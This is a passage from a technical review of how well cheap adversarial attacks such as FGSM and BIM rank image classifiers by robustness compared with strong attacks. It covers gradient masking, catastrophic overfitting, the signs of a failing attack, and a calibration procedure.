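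The study's third line is for CLEVER, a score from *Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2018) that estimates a lower bound on the boundary distance without running an attack. For NASNet, the CLEVER line gives 0.44 hundred-thousandths, more than twice the Carlini-Wagner value, although a true lower bound cannot exceed the distance a successful attack finds. The CLEVER estimates, which used only 100 images, may be wrong, or the two lines may be in different units. Either way, the lines are a poor guide to the size of the distances. The BIM line also reaches zero at 12% error and the Carlini-Wagner line at 15%, so neither can hold for much more accurate models.

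The BIM line changed more than the Carlini-Wagner line when the comparison was repeated on the 327 images that all 18 models classified correctly. The ratio of AlexNet's distortion to NASNet's rose from 3.4 to 5.1 for BIM and fell from 6.9 to 6.4 for Carlini-Wagner. The study gives an identical BIM line for attacks aimed at the least likely class, so one of the two may be a copying error.

The study by Su and colleagues supports the view that different measures agree when models differ greatly in robustness. AlexNet was the most robust model, and MobileNet-0.50-160, a small network for mobile devices, was more vulnerable than AlexNet by every measure. There is less reason to expect agreement on closely related models. Deeper ResNets, Inception networks and DenseNets were slightly more robust than shallower ones of the same family, but the study reports this only for ℓ∞.

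These results do not test FGSM as a distance measure, because its targeted version succeeded less than 3% of the time, too rarely to give an average distortion for each model. Success rates would not have been a safe replacement for distortions. The Carlini-Wagner attack can require the target class to outscore every other class by a set margin, but networks produce scores on different scales, so the same margin is much harder to reach on some than on others. With a margin of 40, the attack almost never succeeded on MobileNet-0.50-160, although that model is among the most vulnerable when measured by distortion.

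### Distortion tables with few models

*Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* gives ℓ∞ distortions for all three attacks, with a separate search over ε for each image. It covers one ordinary network per dataset, so its results cannot be used to rank models, but they show whether the overestimate from a gradient-sign or iterative gradient attack stays the same across networks. Success rates below 100% are in brackets, and each mean covers only successful attacks.

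| Network | Target class | FGSM | BIM | Carlini-Wagner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | easiest | 0.22 | 0.14 | 0.13 |
| MNIST | random | 0.26 (42%) | 0.19 | 0.16 |
| MNIST | hardest | none (0%) | 0.26 | 0.23 |
| CIFAR-10 | easiest | 0.015 (99%) | 0.0078 | 0.0092 |
| CIFAR-10 | random | 0.029 (51%) | 0.014 | 0.013 |
| CIFAR-10 | hardest | 0.34 (1%) | 0.023 | 0.019 |
| ImageNet | untargeted | 0.004 | 0.004 | 0.004 |
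| ImageNet | random | 0.064 (2%) | 0.01 (99%) | 0.006 |
| ImageNet | least likely | none (0%) | 0.03 (98%) | 0.01 |

For the easiest target, FGSM's distortion is 1.7 times Carlini-Wagner's on MNIST and 1.6 times on CIFAR-10. The similarity is encouraging, but two networks are very few. BIM's factor is between 0.85 and 1.08 for easiest-target or untargeted attacks on the three networks. It is between 1.1 and 1.7 with random targets, and between 1.1 and about 3 with the hardest or least likely targets. The ImageNet figures are rounded to one digit, so the factor of 3 is very approximate. BIM therefore seems a more consistent substitute when any error counts as a success. Su and colleagues used random targets, which may have made agreement harder to reach.

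In the untargeted ImageNet row, all three attacks give 0.004, which is one 8-bit step. Carlini and Wagner rounded their results to whole pixel values, so they could not measure a smaller change. They also fixed BIM's step at 1/256. Ordinary ImageNet models are so fragile that many would tie at this value. To rank them by untargeted ℓ∞ distance, an evaluator should use unrounded images and a step size that shrinks with ε.

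*Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks* (2017) introduced the Boundary Attack, which needs only the predicted class, not gradients. The paper compares it with FGSM, DeepFool and Carlini-Wagner on one MNIST network, one CIFAR-10 network and three ImageNet networks (VGG-19, ResNet-50 and Inception-v3). Only the ImageNet networks can be ranked against each other, which gives three pairs.

Its score for each attack is the median squared ℓ2 distance divided by the number of pixel values. If FGSM changes every value by ε, the score is ε², so the comparison has the same mismatch of norms as the DeepFool table. Squaring doesn't change the order of the models, but it turns an overestimate factor of 5 into 25, so an evaluator should take square roots before comparing these factors with those from other studies.

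*Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* covers more networks: four each for MNIST and CIFAR, and three for ImageNet. It compares CLEVER with the average distortions of BIM and Carlini-Wagner. Both attacks succeeded on every image, so the averages include all of them. For targeted attacks, it reports the average distortions of both attacks in ℓ∞.

Eleven networks make 15 pairs within datasets, compared with three in the DeepFool table. Complete agreement on a single dataset would still not be conclusive, because two attacks that ranked models at random would agree completely on three networks one time in six, and on four networks one time in 24. Complete agreement on all three datasets would be much stronger evidence, since it would happen by chance only one time in 3,456. An evaluator with several small groups of models should therefore count the agreeing pairs within each group and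 add up the counts.

### Robust accuracy of 6,466 architectures

Jung and colleagues evaluate far more models but measure robust accuracy, not distortion. They use all 6,466 distinct designs in NAS-Bench-201, a collection made for research on neural architecture search, the automated search for good network designs. The designs share an overall layout but differ in six operations inside a repeated block, such as convolution, pooling or no connection. Each design has three versions, trained in the ordinary way on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet16-120 respectively. ImageNet16-120 contains ImageNet photographs from 120 classes, reduced to 16 by 16 pixels.

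They ran four ℓ∞ attacks on the networks:

| Attack | Work per image at each ε | Main range of ε |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 1 gradient | 0.1/255 to 8/255 |
| PGD | 40 steps | 0.1/255 to 8/255 |
| Auto-PGD with cross-entropy | 100 steps | 0.1/255 to 8/255 |
| Square | 5,000 random-search steps | 0.1/255 to 8/255 |

Square is a random search that uses the network's scores but not its gradients. It tries changes within the ε ball to find the one that gives the lowest margin.

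Jung and colleagues computed Kendall's tau between the rankings for every attack and ε, with CIFAR-10 in the main text and the other two datasets in an appendix. Their heatmaps show less agreement between attacks than between values of ε. The paper's text doesn't report the coefficients, but the underlying accuracies are public, so anyone can compute tau for a particular pair of attacks.

Their architecture search shows the effect of using FGSM to choose a model. They ran several search methods on CIFAR-10, repeating each search 100 times and testing up to 300 networks per search. The table shows the results for local search, which improves a design through small changes and was the method that did best with FGSM. All the attacks used ε = 1/255, and the last row gives the highest accuracy in each column among all 6,466 networks.

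| Network chosen by | No attack | FGSM | PGD | Auto-PGD | Square |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy without attack | 94.65% | 63.95% | 41.17% | 18.74% | 69.59% |
| Accuracy under FGSM | 93.86% | 69.10% | 48.27% | 23.18% | 69.47% |
| Best in each column | 94.68% | 69.24% | 58.85% | 54.02% | 73.61% |

The search found networks within 0.2 percentage points of the best possible FGSM accuracy. Choosing networks by FGSM accuracy instead of clean accuracy raised accuracy by seven points under PGD and by more than four under Auto-PGD. But the chosen networks were still 11 points below the best under PGD and 31 points below the best under Auto-PGD.

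Searching with FGSM slightly lowered accuracy against Square with two of the four search methods and slightly raised it with the other two. Jung and colleagues' conclusion that it improved robustness to all the attacks is therefore not quite right.

The large difference between PGD and Auto-PGD on the same networks is a reason for caution in using this PGD as the reference. According to the paper, it aims at the least likely class, which is harder than causing any error. Its step size also appears to be a thirtieth of ε, so 40 steps cover only 1.33ε and leave little room to correct a wrong move. Comparing FGSM only with this PGD would therefore make FGSM look better than it is.

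The results also depend on the dataset. When Jung and colleagues compared the rankings of the same designs on different datasets, tau was positive under FGSM but close to zero or negative under the iterative attacks. FGSM's ranking is therefore more stable, but not necessarily more accurate. It may partly reflect clean accuracy or some other property that carries over between datasets. The stronger attacks also reduce many ordinary networks to very low accuracy at larger ε, where small differences decide the order. Good agreement between FGSM and a strong attack on CIFAR-10 does not guarantee good agreement on CIFAR-100.

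The Jacobian of a network is the matrix of its scores' gradients with respect to the input. Its size shows how sharply the scores change near the original image, and measuring it requires no attack. On CIFAR-10, ranking the networks by this size agreed well with the FGSM ranking, and with the other attacks at small ε. The agreement with FGSM may arise because both use only the gradient at the original image. At larger ε the agreement with the other attacks broke down, especially for Auto-PGD. For ordinary networks, whose boundary distances are small, an evaluator should therefore compare attacks at small ε, where the local gradient is more informative and fewer models tie near zero.

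### A cheap protocol against AutoAttack

The four attacks in AutoAttack have fixed settings, so evaluators do not have to tune them for each model. The attacks are Auto-PGD with the cross-entropy loss, Auto-PGD with the DLR loss, a targeted version of FAB, and Square, which can still work when a model's gradients are misleading. RobustBench, a public ranking of defended models, uses AutoAttack as its standard test.

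In *Beyond Accuracy*, Hesse, Bağcı and colleagues (2025) compared it with a protocol that needs much less compute, using 326 ImageNet models. They attacked each model with FGSM and ten-step PGD at ε = 8/255 and divided both robust accuracies by the model's accuracy without an attack. The score is the geometric mean of the two ratios.

This score can be much higher than the share of images that survive both attacks. If 36% of images survive FGSM and 1% survive PGD, the score is 6%, although at most 1% can have survived both. An evaluator who has already run both attacks should count an image as robust only if neither succeeds.

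The rank correlation between this score and AutoAttack was 0.64, which Hesse and colleagues call fairly high. If it is a Spearman correlation, as elsewhere in their study, and the scores roughly follow bell curves, the two methods would order about 73% of pairs of models the same way, compared with 50% by chance.

Their group averages show where the two methods differ most. Each row compares matched sets of models, and a score of 1 means the attack caused no loss of accuracy.

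| First group → second group | FGSM and PGD | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary → adversarially trained | 0.12 → 0.52 | 0.04 → 0.68 |
| Ordinary → A1 training recipe | 0.12 → 0.47 | 0.03 → 0.05 |
| Ordinary → self-supervised, then fine-tuned | 0.16 → 0.24 | 0.07 → 0.07 |
| Ordinary → semi-supervised | 0.13 → 0.20 | 0.04 → 0.04 |
| Transformers, smaller → larger training set | 0.21 → 0.17 | 0.09 → 0.05 |
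| Ordinary → vision-language | 0.18 → 0.10 | 0.09 → 0.01 |

Under both FGSM/PGD and AutoAttack, adversarial training improves scores, and vision-language models score lower than their ordinary counterparts. The results differ for A1, a 600-epoch recipe for ordinary classifiers that doesn't use adversarial training. A1 models score almost as high as adversarially trained ones under FGSM and PGD, but barely higher than ordinary models under AutoAttack. Two shorter recipes, A2 and A3, show the same pattern. Under FGSM and PGD, A2 scores 0.41 and A3 scores 0.32, but both score 0.05 under AutoAttack.

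The adversarially trained models score higher under AutoAttack than under the low-compute protocol, which is suspicious because a stronger attack at the same ε should leave less accuracy. AutoAttack most likely used a smaller ε, perhaps the 4/255 that RobustBench uses for ImageNet. If so, the correlation of 0.64 reflects changes in both the attack and ε, and it may understate how well the attacks agree at equal ε. A smaller ε cannot explain why the A1 models' scores fell from 0.47 to 0.05, however, because it would have raised them. The low-compute attacks must have missed many errors.

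Hesse and colleagues still prefer the protocol that needs less compute for comparing models on nine qualities, including calibration and fairness. One reason is that AutoAttack reduced nearly all the models without robust training to an accuracy below 0.1, which makes them hard to tell apart. Hesse and colleagues also point out that almost none of their conclusions about groups of models would change under AutoAttack. But a weaker attack is a poor way to avoid ties, because it separates models partly by how well they resist that particular attack. Lowering ε or measuring distances would also separate the fragile models, while keeping the stronger attack.

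The choice of protocol had a large effect on the overall ranking, which adds up how many standard deviations a model lies from the mean on each quality. Under the low-compute protocol, the mean robustness score was 0.2 and the standard deviation 0.11, so a typical adversarially trained model at 0.52 was about three standard deviations above the mean. Under AutoAttack, the mean was 0.04 and the standard deviation 0.03, so a model at 0.68 was about 21 standard deviations above the mean. The top five models in the AutoAttack ranking were all adversarially trained. The standard deviation of 0.03 cannot have been calculated over all 326 models, since the 11 adversarially trained ones alone would raise it above 0.1. Evaluators who combine robustness with other measures should therefore check how the robustness scores are scaled, because the scaling can matter more than the order of the scores.

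### Four models in a 2026 study

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Model Robustness via Fisher Information*, proposed a robustness measure based on how strongly a model's output probabilities react to small input changes. To test it, they also ran 20-step versions of PGD and Carlini-Wagner at ε = 8/255. These are the attacks' success rates on four CIFAR-10 models:

| Model | Carlini-Wagner | PGD |
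|---|---|---|
| VGG16 | 14.29% | 55.95% |
| ResNet18 | 22.97% | 89.19% |
| ViT-B-16 | 39.39% | 96.97% |
| DenseNet121 | 54.55% | 94.81% |

The attacks rank five of the six model pairs the same way, for a tau of 0.67. They differ only on ViT-B-16 and DenseNet121, and that disagreement may be noise. The study describes samples of 500 images, and at that size the difference of about two percentage points under PGD would be less than two standard errors. The percentages also match whole numbers of images out of 66 for ViT-B-16 and 77 for DenseNet121, which suggests that the samples were smaller. In that case, PGD failed on two images for one model and four for the other.

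PGD was the stronger attack on all four models, so Carlini-Wagner is not a suitable reference here. PGD also saved little time. On a ResNet18 trained for CIFAR-100, it took 83 seconds and Carlini-Wagner took 96, while on ViT-B-16 PGD was slower. The researchers advise against relying on the PGD results because they used a different attack during training.

They also attacked ResNet18 models for three datasets. Both attacks succeeded most often on ImageNet, but Carlini-Wagner succeeded more often on CIFAR-100 than on a set of medical images, while PGD succeeded more often on the medical images. The ranking of datasets can therefore depend on the attack when the measure is success at one ε, even though distortion tables usually make datasets look easy to rank.

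### Language models

Researchers have tried the same idea on language models, where an attack searches for a prompt that makes the model give a harmful answer. *Fast Proxies for LLM Robustness Evaluation* (Beyer, Schuchardt and colleagues, 2025) tested 33 models with a set of six compute-intensive attacks and with several that need less compute. Direct harmful requests, with no attack, rarely succeeded on the more robust models, but their success rates predicted the results of the full set with a rank correlation of 0.94, using about a thousandth of the compute.

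## When the cheap ranking is wrong, and how it shows

A gradient-sign attack can rank two models in the wrong order when it overestimates one model's boundary distances much more than the other's. Defences that disturb the gradient are the best-known cause, but ordinary choices such as network width or weight decay can have the same effect.

### Gradient masking

A model masks its gradients when small changes to an image would fool it, but the gradient is zero, undefined or too erratic to lead an attack to them. The decision boundary may be as close as before, but FGSM and BIM no longer find it.

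Defensive distillation masks gradients by producing very large scores. A network is trained to copy another network's probabilities while the training code divides its scores by a constant, the temperature. To give confident answers despite the division, the network learns scores that are larger by roughly that constant, and they stay that large when the division is removed after training. With a temperature of 100, a margin of 5 becomes 500. The cross-entropy gradient then rounds to zero, as in the whale example, so FGSM and BIM leave the input unchanged.

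Pintor, Demetrio and colleagues (2022), in *Indicators of Attack Failure*, repeated flawed evaluations of seven defences on 100 test images each, then repaired the attacks. The table gives robust accuracy before and after, with an adversarially trained network for comparison:

| Defence | What went wrong | Original attack | Repaired attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defensive distillation | Gradients round to zero | 95% | 1% |
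| Detector of adversarial images | Tiny gradients, too few steps | 77% | 1% |
| Deep neural rejection | Attack stuck in a "reject" class | 75% | 3% |
| JPEG compression | No usable derivative | 74% | 1% |
| k-winners-take-all | Erratic gradients | 67% | 9% |
| Diverse ensemble | Only ten steps | 48% | 0% |
| Random input transformations | Random gradients | 32% | 0% |
| Adversarial training | Nothing found | 48% | no repair needed |

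Under the original attacks, five defences appeared more robust than adversarial training and a sixth tied with it. Under the repaired attacks, all six were far less robust than adversarial training. The table mixes different networks, so it is not a strict ranking, but errors this large would hide most real differences between models.

For distillation, the fix is to compute the loss from the scores instead of the probabilities. A better optimiser alone does not help. Auto-PGD left 99% of the images correctly classified when it used cross-entropy, and none when it used the DLR loss.

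JPEG compression rounds numbers, and the gradient of a rounding function is zero almost everywhere, so backpropagating through it gives no useful signal. The original evaluation instead attacked the undefended network and transferred the images to the defended one, which rarely worked. Pintor and colleagues kept the real compression in the forward pass but treated it as if it changed nothing in the backward pass, a technique called backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA).

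A random layer gives a different gradient each time, so a step that helps on one call may do harm on the next. The k-winners-take-all network, which keeps only the largest activations in each layer, is deterministic, but its loss jumps so often that its gradient is just as unreliable. Averaging over many random draws or nearby points helps in both cases. For k-winners-take-all, the repaired attack averaged over 2,000 points, so it no longer took little compute.

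### Networks trained on one-step attacks

Training on FGSM images lowers a network's loss at the one point that FGSM generates for each image. The network can reach a low loss there by becoming robust throughout the ε ball, or by distorting its loss surface near the image so that FGSM generates a harmless point. Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues (2017) call the second outcome a degenerate minimum in *Ensemble Adversarial Training*, and they found it in ImageNet networks trained on one-step attacks.

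A one-step attack reached 19% of the loss that an iterative attack found on an ordinary Inception v3, but only 7% on a copy trained against one-step attacks. The copy's loss curved too sharply near the images for a single gradient to give a good attack direction. Its gradients were larger on average, so the loss was not flat there.

The researchers then tried a random first move. Their attack shifts every pixel by ε/2 up or down at random, computes one gradient there, and uses the other half of the budget on a gradient-sign step. They compared it with an ordinary single step, with two gradient-sign steps of ε/2, and with one-step images transferred from another network. These are the error rates on 10,000 images at ε = 16/256, with all attacks aimed at the least likely class:

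| Network | One step | Random move, then a step | Two steps | Best transferred attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inception v3 | 69.6% | 80.0% | 86.3% | 43.8% |
| Inception v4 | 60.2% | 70.5% | 78.5% | 39.2% |
| Inception-ResNet v2 | 50.7% | 56.3% | 69.9% | 38.0% |
| Inception v3, trained on one-step attacks | 26.6% | 64.8% | 58.3% | 36.3% |
| Inception-ResNet v2, trained on one-step attacks | 21.4% | 37.5% | 41.6% | 31.0% |

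On the adversarially trained Inception v3, a random first step worked better than a first step along the gradient. Transferred images fooled both adversarially trained networks more often than images made from those networks' own gradients, but fooled the three ordinary networks much less often.

The effect on the ranking is smaller than one would expect from these numbers. The trained Inception v3's error rate is 24 points below the ordinary Inception-ResNet v2's with one step, but 8.5 points above it with the random move. Taking the highest error rate in each row, however, leaves the trained network 5 points ahead and ranks all five networks in the same order as the single step did. The one-step attack therefore greatly exaggerated the benefit of training but got the order right, at least compared with these other weak attacks.

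The one-step attack ranked two networks in the wrong order when Tramèr and colleagues changed the training. They took some of the attack images from other, fixed networks, so that the network being trained could not weaken those attacks by distorting its own loss surface. One version looked less robust than the earlier adversarially trained Inception v3 under the one-step attack, with an error rate of 43.3% compared with 26.6%. Under the strongest of 20 transferred attacks, however, its error rate was lower, at 33.4% compared with 40.8%. The newer network did worse on the one-step attack because its gradients were more informative. Both networks did about equally badly against iterative attacks that used their own gradients.

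The degenerate solution can also appear suddenly during training, which *Fast is better than free* (Wong, Rice and Kolter, 2020) called catastrophic overfitting. *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training* (Andriushchenko and Flammarion, 2020) reports an example on CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255. Around epoch 23, accuracy under PGD fell from 40.1% to zero, while accuracy under FGSM rose from 43.5% to 86.7%. An evaluator who used FGSM to choose among training checkpoints, where its speed is most useful, would have picked a network with no robustness.

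An evaluator could not have predicted the collapse from the earlier FGSM results. Until then, the average loss under PGD was never more than 1.05 times the loss under FGSM, so an overestimate factor measured on an early checkpoint may be useless for a later one.

Gradient alignment does reveal the collapse. It is the cosine of the angle between the loss gradient at an image and the gradient at a random point in the ε ball around it, averaged over images. It equals 1 if the loss is linear in the ball and is near 0 if the two gradients are unrelated. Measuring it takes only two gradients per image. In the CIFAR-10 example, it fell from 0.95 to 0.05 within an epoch.

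Andriushchenko and Flammarion reproduced the collapse in a network with one convolutional layer of four filters, so it doesn't require a deep network. One filter had become an edge detector that amplified small noise enough to switch many ReLUs on or off. Setting that filter to zero raised the alignment from 0.08 to 0.71.

Networks can also overfit to attacks other than FGSM. *Understanding Catastrophic Overfitting in Adversarial Training* (2021) found the same collapse in networks trained on one-step DeepFool images. *Fast is better than free* recommends a random start for FGSM training, but Andriushchenko and Flammarion found that on CIFAR-10 this only raised the largest workable ε from 6/255 to 9/255. At 10/255, accuracy under PGD was again zero. They prevented the collapse by adding a penalty for poor gradient alignment, which made training about three times slower. An evaluator who cannot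 change the training can still check for this collapse by running PGD on a small batch at every checkpoint. *Fast is better than free* uses this test to stop training before the network loses its robustness.

The problem is still current. *SORA* (2026) includes plain FGSM training as a baseline because it is known to fail this way. In *FastAT Benchmark*, Pan and Yao (2026) used PGD and AutoAttack to compare 21 training methods, most of them designed to make one-step training safe. Their CIFAR-10 averages give a Spearman's rho of 0.91 between 50-step PGD and AutoAttack, so the two rankings mostly agreed.

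Ten-step PGD accuracy was a very poor guide to the robustness of one method, ELLE, which encourages a locally linear loss. ELLE's accuracy under AutoAttack averaged 32.5% over three training runs, with a standard deviation of 25.3 points. If two of the runs had similar accuracy, the published averages imply that the third scored about 47% under ten-step PGD, 37% under 50 steps and 3% under AutoAttack. Pan and Yao kept the checkpoint with the best ten-step PGD accuracy in each run, which avoids networks that have visibly collapsed but can favour one that resists only short PGD attacks.

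### The fine-tuned network in the DeepFool paper

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues gave an early example of an attack that takes little compute giving a misleading measure of how a change affected a single network's robustness. They fine-tuned their Network in Network model for CIFAR-10 on FGSM images and measured its robustness after each extra epoch with both FGSM and DeepFool, dividing each measurement by the same attack's value for the original network. FGSM overstated the gain in robustness and did not show the drop after the first extra epoch. The paper plots these results but does not give the numbers.

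Dividing by the value from before fine-tuning cancels FGSM's overestimate factor only if fine-tuning leaves that factor unchanged. If the true distance falls by 5% and the factor rises by 15%, the FGSM estimate rises by about 9% (0.95 × 1.15 ≈ 1.09). Training on FGSM images could well raise the factor, since it teaches the network to resist the FGSM step.

In related experiments with a higher learning rate, fine-tuning on FGSM images raised the same network's test error from 11.5% to 21.2%. Fine-tuning on DeepFool images lowered it slightly, to 11.2%, and raised robustness by about 40%. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues suggest that the FGSM changes were too large to be useful for training. Enlarging DeepFool's changes by a factor of two or three also made the fine-tuned network less robust, which supports this explanation. The 40% gain needs an independent check because DeepFool was used both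 to make the training images and to measure robustness.

The warning sign in such a case is that two attacks give different results for the direction or size of a change. The evaluator should then measure both versions of the network with a strong attack that was not used in training.

### Numerical failures in ordinary networks

Lee and Chandrakasan found that undefended networks can have the same problem as distilled ones. If nothing in training restrains the weights, the scores can grow until the loss is almost zero. On a small CIFAR-10 network, the images on which FGSM failed had an average margin of 18.7, compared with 7.2 for those on which it succeeded, and their gradients were about 60 times smaller. Aiming the step at the second most likely class makes the loss large again. At ε = 8/255, this reduced accuracy under FGSM from 14.0% to 3.1%.

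ReLUs and max pooling, which passes on only the largest value in each small region, cause a subtler error. The gradient reflects only the units active at the original image, but the attack changes which units are active. In the small network, an FGSM step of 8/255 switched 7.7% of the ReLUs and 20.6% of the max-pooling units. The repair replaces both operations with smooth substitutes in the backward pass only. On a wide residual network for photographs of house numbers, this reduced accuracy under FGSM from 49.7% to 39.7% at ε = 4/255, though the effect on PGD was usually small.

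Together, the two repairs can change a ranking. These are accuracies at ε = 4/255 on TinyImageNet, a smaller version of ImageNet with 200 classes:

| Network | FGSM | FGSM, repaired | PGD | PGD, repaired |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wide residual network | 19.8% | 2.9% | 2.0% | 0.4% |
| VGG-11 | 11.3% | 7.4% | 7.9% | 4.2% |
| VGG-11 with batch normalisation | 4.2% | 3.1% | 0.6% | 0.5% |

Plain FGSM ranks the wide residual network first by a large margin. Repaired FGSM ranks it last by a small margin and gives the same order as repaired PGD. The repairs add only a few gradient computations per image, so FGSM still takes little compute.

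Numerical errors can also create a trend where there is hardly any. A CIFAR-10 network 16 times as wide as another appeared 10.1 points more robust under ℓ2 PGD at ε = 1, but the repairs reduced the gap to 0.4 points. The wider network's apparent advantage came mainly from losses close to zero. Pruning, which removes small weights, appeared to reduce another network's accuracy under attack by more than 25 points, but with the repairs the drop was about one point.

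The repairs do not fix every ranking. Lee and Chandrakasan trained one wide network with a weight decay that grew excessively during training, and another with a penalty on the size of its input gradients. Accuracy was 47.8% for the first and 24.9% for the second under FGSM, but 1.9% and 12.8% under PGD. With the repairs, FGSM still ranked the first network higher, by 36.5% to 23.2%, because one step was too few even with a more accurate calculation.

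### Too few steps or a bad step size

Short iterative attacks also make the network with excessive weight decay look more robust than it is. At an ℓ2 budget of 0.5, its accuracy under five steps of PGD was 7.1%, compared with 0.1% for a network trained without regularisation. With 100 steps, the advantage disappeared. The error is more serious for the diverse ensemble in the table of defences. Its accuracy under ten steps was 48%, matching that of the adversarially trained network, but fell to zero under 100 steps.

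The simplest test is to double the number of steps and see whether the distances still shrink or the order of the models changes. The step size needs a separate test, because more steps do not always make up for a bad step size. Starting in a direction where the loss curves strongly can save computation. With five gradients in total, two of them used to choose the starting direction, accuracy fell from 7.1% to 4.8% or 3.6%, depending on the method.

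The accuracy measured by an attack can also level off as steps are added and still be misleading. In Pan and Yao's comparison, a one-step training method called SSAT had CIFAR-10 accuracies of 52.4%, 51.7% and 51.5% under PGD with 10, 20 and 50 steps, so the attack seemed to have converged. SSAT also seemed better than ordinary PGD training, which had 46.3% under 50 steps. More PGD steps on the same loss had not revealed SSAT's weakness, but AutoAttack reduced its accuracy to 38.3%, below the 44.3% for PGD training.

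### Signs of a failing attack

Some results reveal that an attack has missed an adversarial example. FGSM's image lies inside the ε ball that BIM searches, so BIM should never do worse at the same ε. If FGSM fools the model on an image and BIM does not, BIM has failed on that image. Counting these failures is more informative than comparing the two attacks' average results, which can hide them.

An attack with access to the gradients should also do better than one without. If random noise, a search that uses only scores, or images transferred from another model work better, the gradients are probably misleading. The difference may be small. On Lee and Chandrakasan's small CIFAR-10 network, accuracy was 13.2% under transferred FGSM images and 14.0% under FGSM images made with its own gradients, and the cause was near-zero losses. Similarly, RobustBench flags an evaluation as possibly flawed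 if AutoAttack's random search finds a lower robust accuracy than the gradient attacks do.

An attack's success rate should approach 100% as ε grows. This test is more useful for BIM than for FGSM, whose success need not rise steadily with ε even without masking. With pixel values from 0 to 1, a uniform mid-grey image lies within an ℓ∞ distance of 0.5 of every possible image, and the classifier assigns it to just one class. On a balanced test set with ten classes, true robust accuracy at ε = 0.5 therefore cannot exceed 10%. If an attack leaves accuracy at 40% for this ε, it has missed adversarial examples that a single forward pass on the grey image would have found.

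Pintor and colleagues turned the common failures into six automatic checks:

| What to check | Warning sign | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient at the original image | It is zero or the code returns an error | Use a substitute derivative in the backward pass |
| Loss at 100 random points within an ℓ2 distance of 0.001 | It differs from the original loss by 10% or more on average | Average over random draws |
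| Images along the attack's path | An earlier image fools the model but the last does not | Keep the best image |
| Best loss so far | The last ten steps account for at least 1% of its total improvement | Change the number or size of steps |
| Images made on a substitute model | They fool the substitute but not the real model | Attack the whole defended model |
| Attack with no limit on ε | It fails | Change the loss |

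The gradient and random-point checks come before the main attack and need only about ten images. The checks on the path, the best loss and the substitute model follow the attack. If the attack still fails and none of these checks explains why, the evaluator runs it without a limit on ε, again on a small sample. FGSM has no path to inspect, so the path and best-loss checks apply only to iterative attacks. Discarding successful images along the path is a common fault, which Pintor and colleagues found in the PGD code of four popular libraries: Foolbox, CleverHans, Torchattacks and the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox.

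Pintor and colleagues acknowledge that an attack can pass all six checks and still be weak. They also ran Auto-PGD on six published robust models, and on every one the attack without a limit on ε failed for some of the ten images tested. They conclude that these evaluations are unreliable, but getting stuck far from an image does not show that the attack missed an error within 8/255. A warning like this is a good reason to run a different attack, which is the only way to find out whether the robust accuracy was too high.

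### Judging defences with cheap attacks

These failures support the objection that nobody should use low-compute attacks to judge a defence. Tramèr and colleagues call robustness to single-step attacks misleading for the networks they studied.

An attack can greatly overestimate the minimal distortion and still compare two networks correctly, as long as it overestimates by a similar factor on both. The exact distances computed by Carlini and colleagues support this in principle, since the Carlini-Wagner attack's errors on the ordinary and the adversarially trained network almost cancelled out. But Carlini-Wagner is a strong attack, and the result does not show that FGSM's factors would have been as similar.

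A ranking by FGSM accuracy can place some defences correctly and others wrongly. In Lee and Chandrakasan's comparison of regularisation methods, a network trained on PGD images came first of seven under both attacks, with an accuracy of 67.6% under FGSM and 65.6% under PGD. The network with the input-gradient penalty came sixth under FGSM but second under PGD.

The reply is hard to apply because an evaluator cannot tell from FGSM alone whether the factors are similar. Checking requires a stronger attack on the models being compared, and testing an earlier checkpoint may not be enough, because catastrophic overfitting can begin later in training. For a new defence, the reply therefore leads to nearly the same practice as the objection. The evaluator can use FGSM to help choose which versions to examine, but has to confirm the result with a strong attack.

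Plain FGSM can also misrank models that have no defence, which the objection doesn't cover. It ranked the undefended wide residual network on TinyImageNet first, when that network belonged at or near the bottom. Undefended models therefore need the same checks whenever they differ in architecture, regularisation or the size of their scores.

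## Using a cheap attack to rank models, step by step

An evaluator can rank models mostly with a fast attack if they also run a strong attack on a sample of images for every model. Comparing the two attacks on that sample shows how much the fast one overestimates distances for each model, so the evaluator can correct for it.

1. Choose the norm and decide what the ranking is for, such as mean distance or robust accuracy at a particular ε.
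2. Run BIM with a search over ε on every test image and every model, with the same settings throughout.
3. Draw a random subset of the images and run a strong minimal-distortion attack on it for every model.
4. For each model, divide the mean BIM distance on the subset by the mean strong distance. The result is the model's overestimate factor.
5. Divide the model's mean BIM distance over all images by this factor.
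6. If two corrected distances are too close to call, run the strong attack on more images for those two models.
7. Report the BIM distances and the corrected ones, with the factors, the subset size and the number of failed attacks.

Robustness curves can cross, so an evaluator who needs the order at ε = 4/255 should not use mean distances.

The factor in line 4 is the mean BIM distance divided by the mean true distance, which can differ from the average of the per-image ratios. Suppose two images have true distances of 0.01 and 0.09, and BIM finds 0.02 and 0.09. The per-image ratios are 2 and 1, which average 1.5, but the ratio of the means is 0.055/0.050 = 1.1. Only the ratio of the means recovers the true mean from the BIM mean. For a ranking by median distance, the factor should be a ratio of medians.

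### Why not rank by the subset alone

The strong attack on the subset already gives a ranking. Running BIM on all the images makes that ranking more precise. Let $S^2$ be the variance of the strong distances, $m$ the size of the subset and $n$ the total number of images. The plain subset mean has a variance of $S^2/m$. If a straight line fitted to the BIM distances explains a share $R^2$ of the variance, the corrected mean has a variance of roughly

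$$S^2\left(\frac{1-R^2}{m} + \frac{R^2}{n}\right).$$

When the strong attack is run on only 100 of 10,000 images and $R^2$ is 0.95, the corrected mean is as precise as the mean from a strong attack on about 1,700 images. With an $R^2$ of 0.8, which is closer to what FGSM achieved on small networks, that number falls to about 480.

How much computation this saves depends on the strong attack. Running the 12,000-pass ensemble on 10,000 images for each of five models takes 600 million passes. A short BIM search with ten trials of ten steps takes about 200 passes per image, or 10 million for all five models, and running the ensemble on 500 images per model adds 30 million. The total of 40 million is a fifteenth of the computation. But if the strong attack is a single FMN run of 2,000 passes and the BIM search is just as long, the procedure saves no computation, and it is better to run FMN on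 every image.

### Linear and quantile calibration

Dividing by one factor assumes that BIM overestimates all distances by the same proportion. A line with an intercept is more flexible:

$$\hat d(x) = \beta_1\, a(x) + \beta_0,$$

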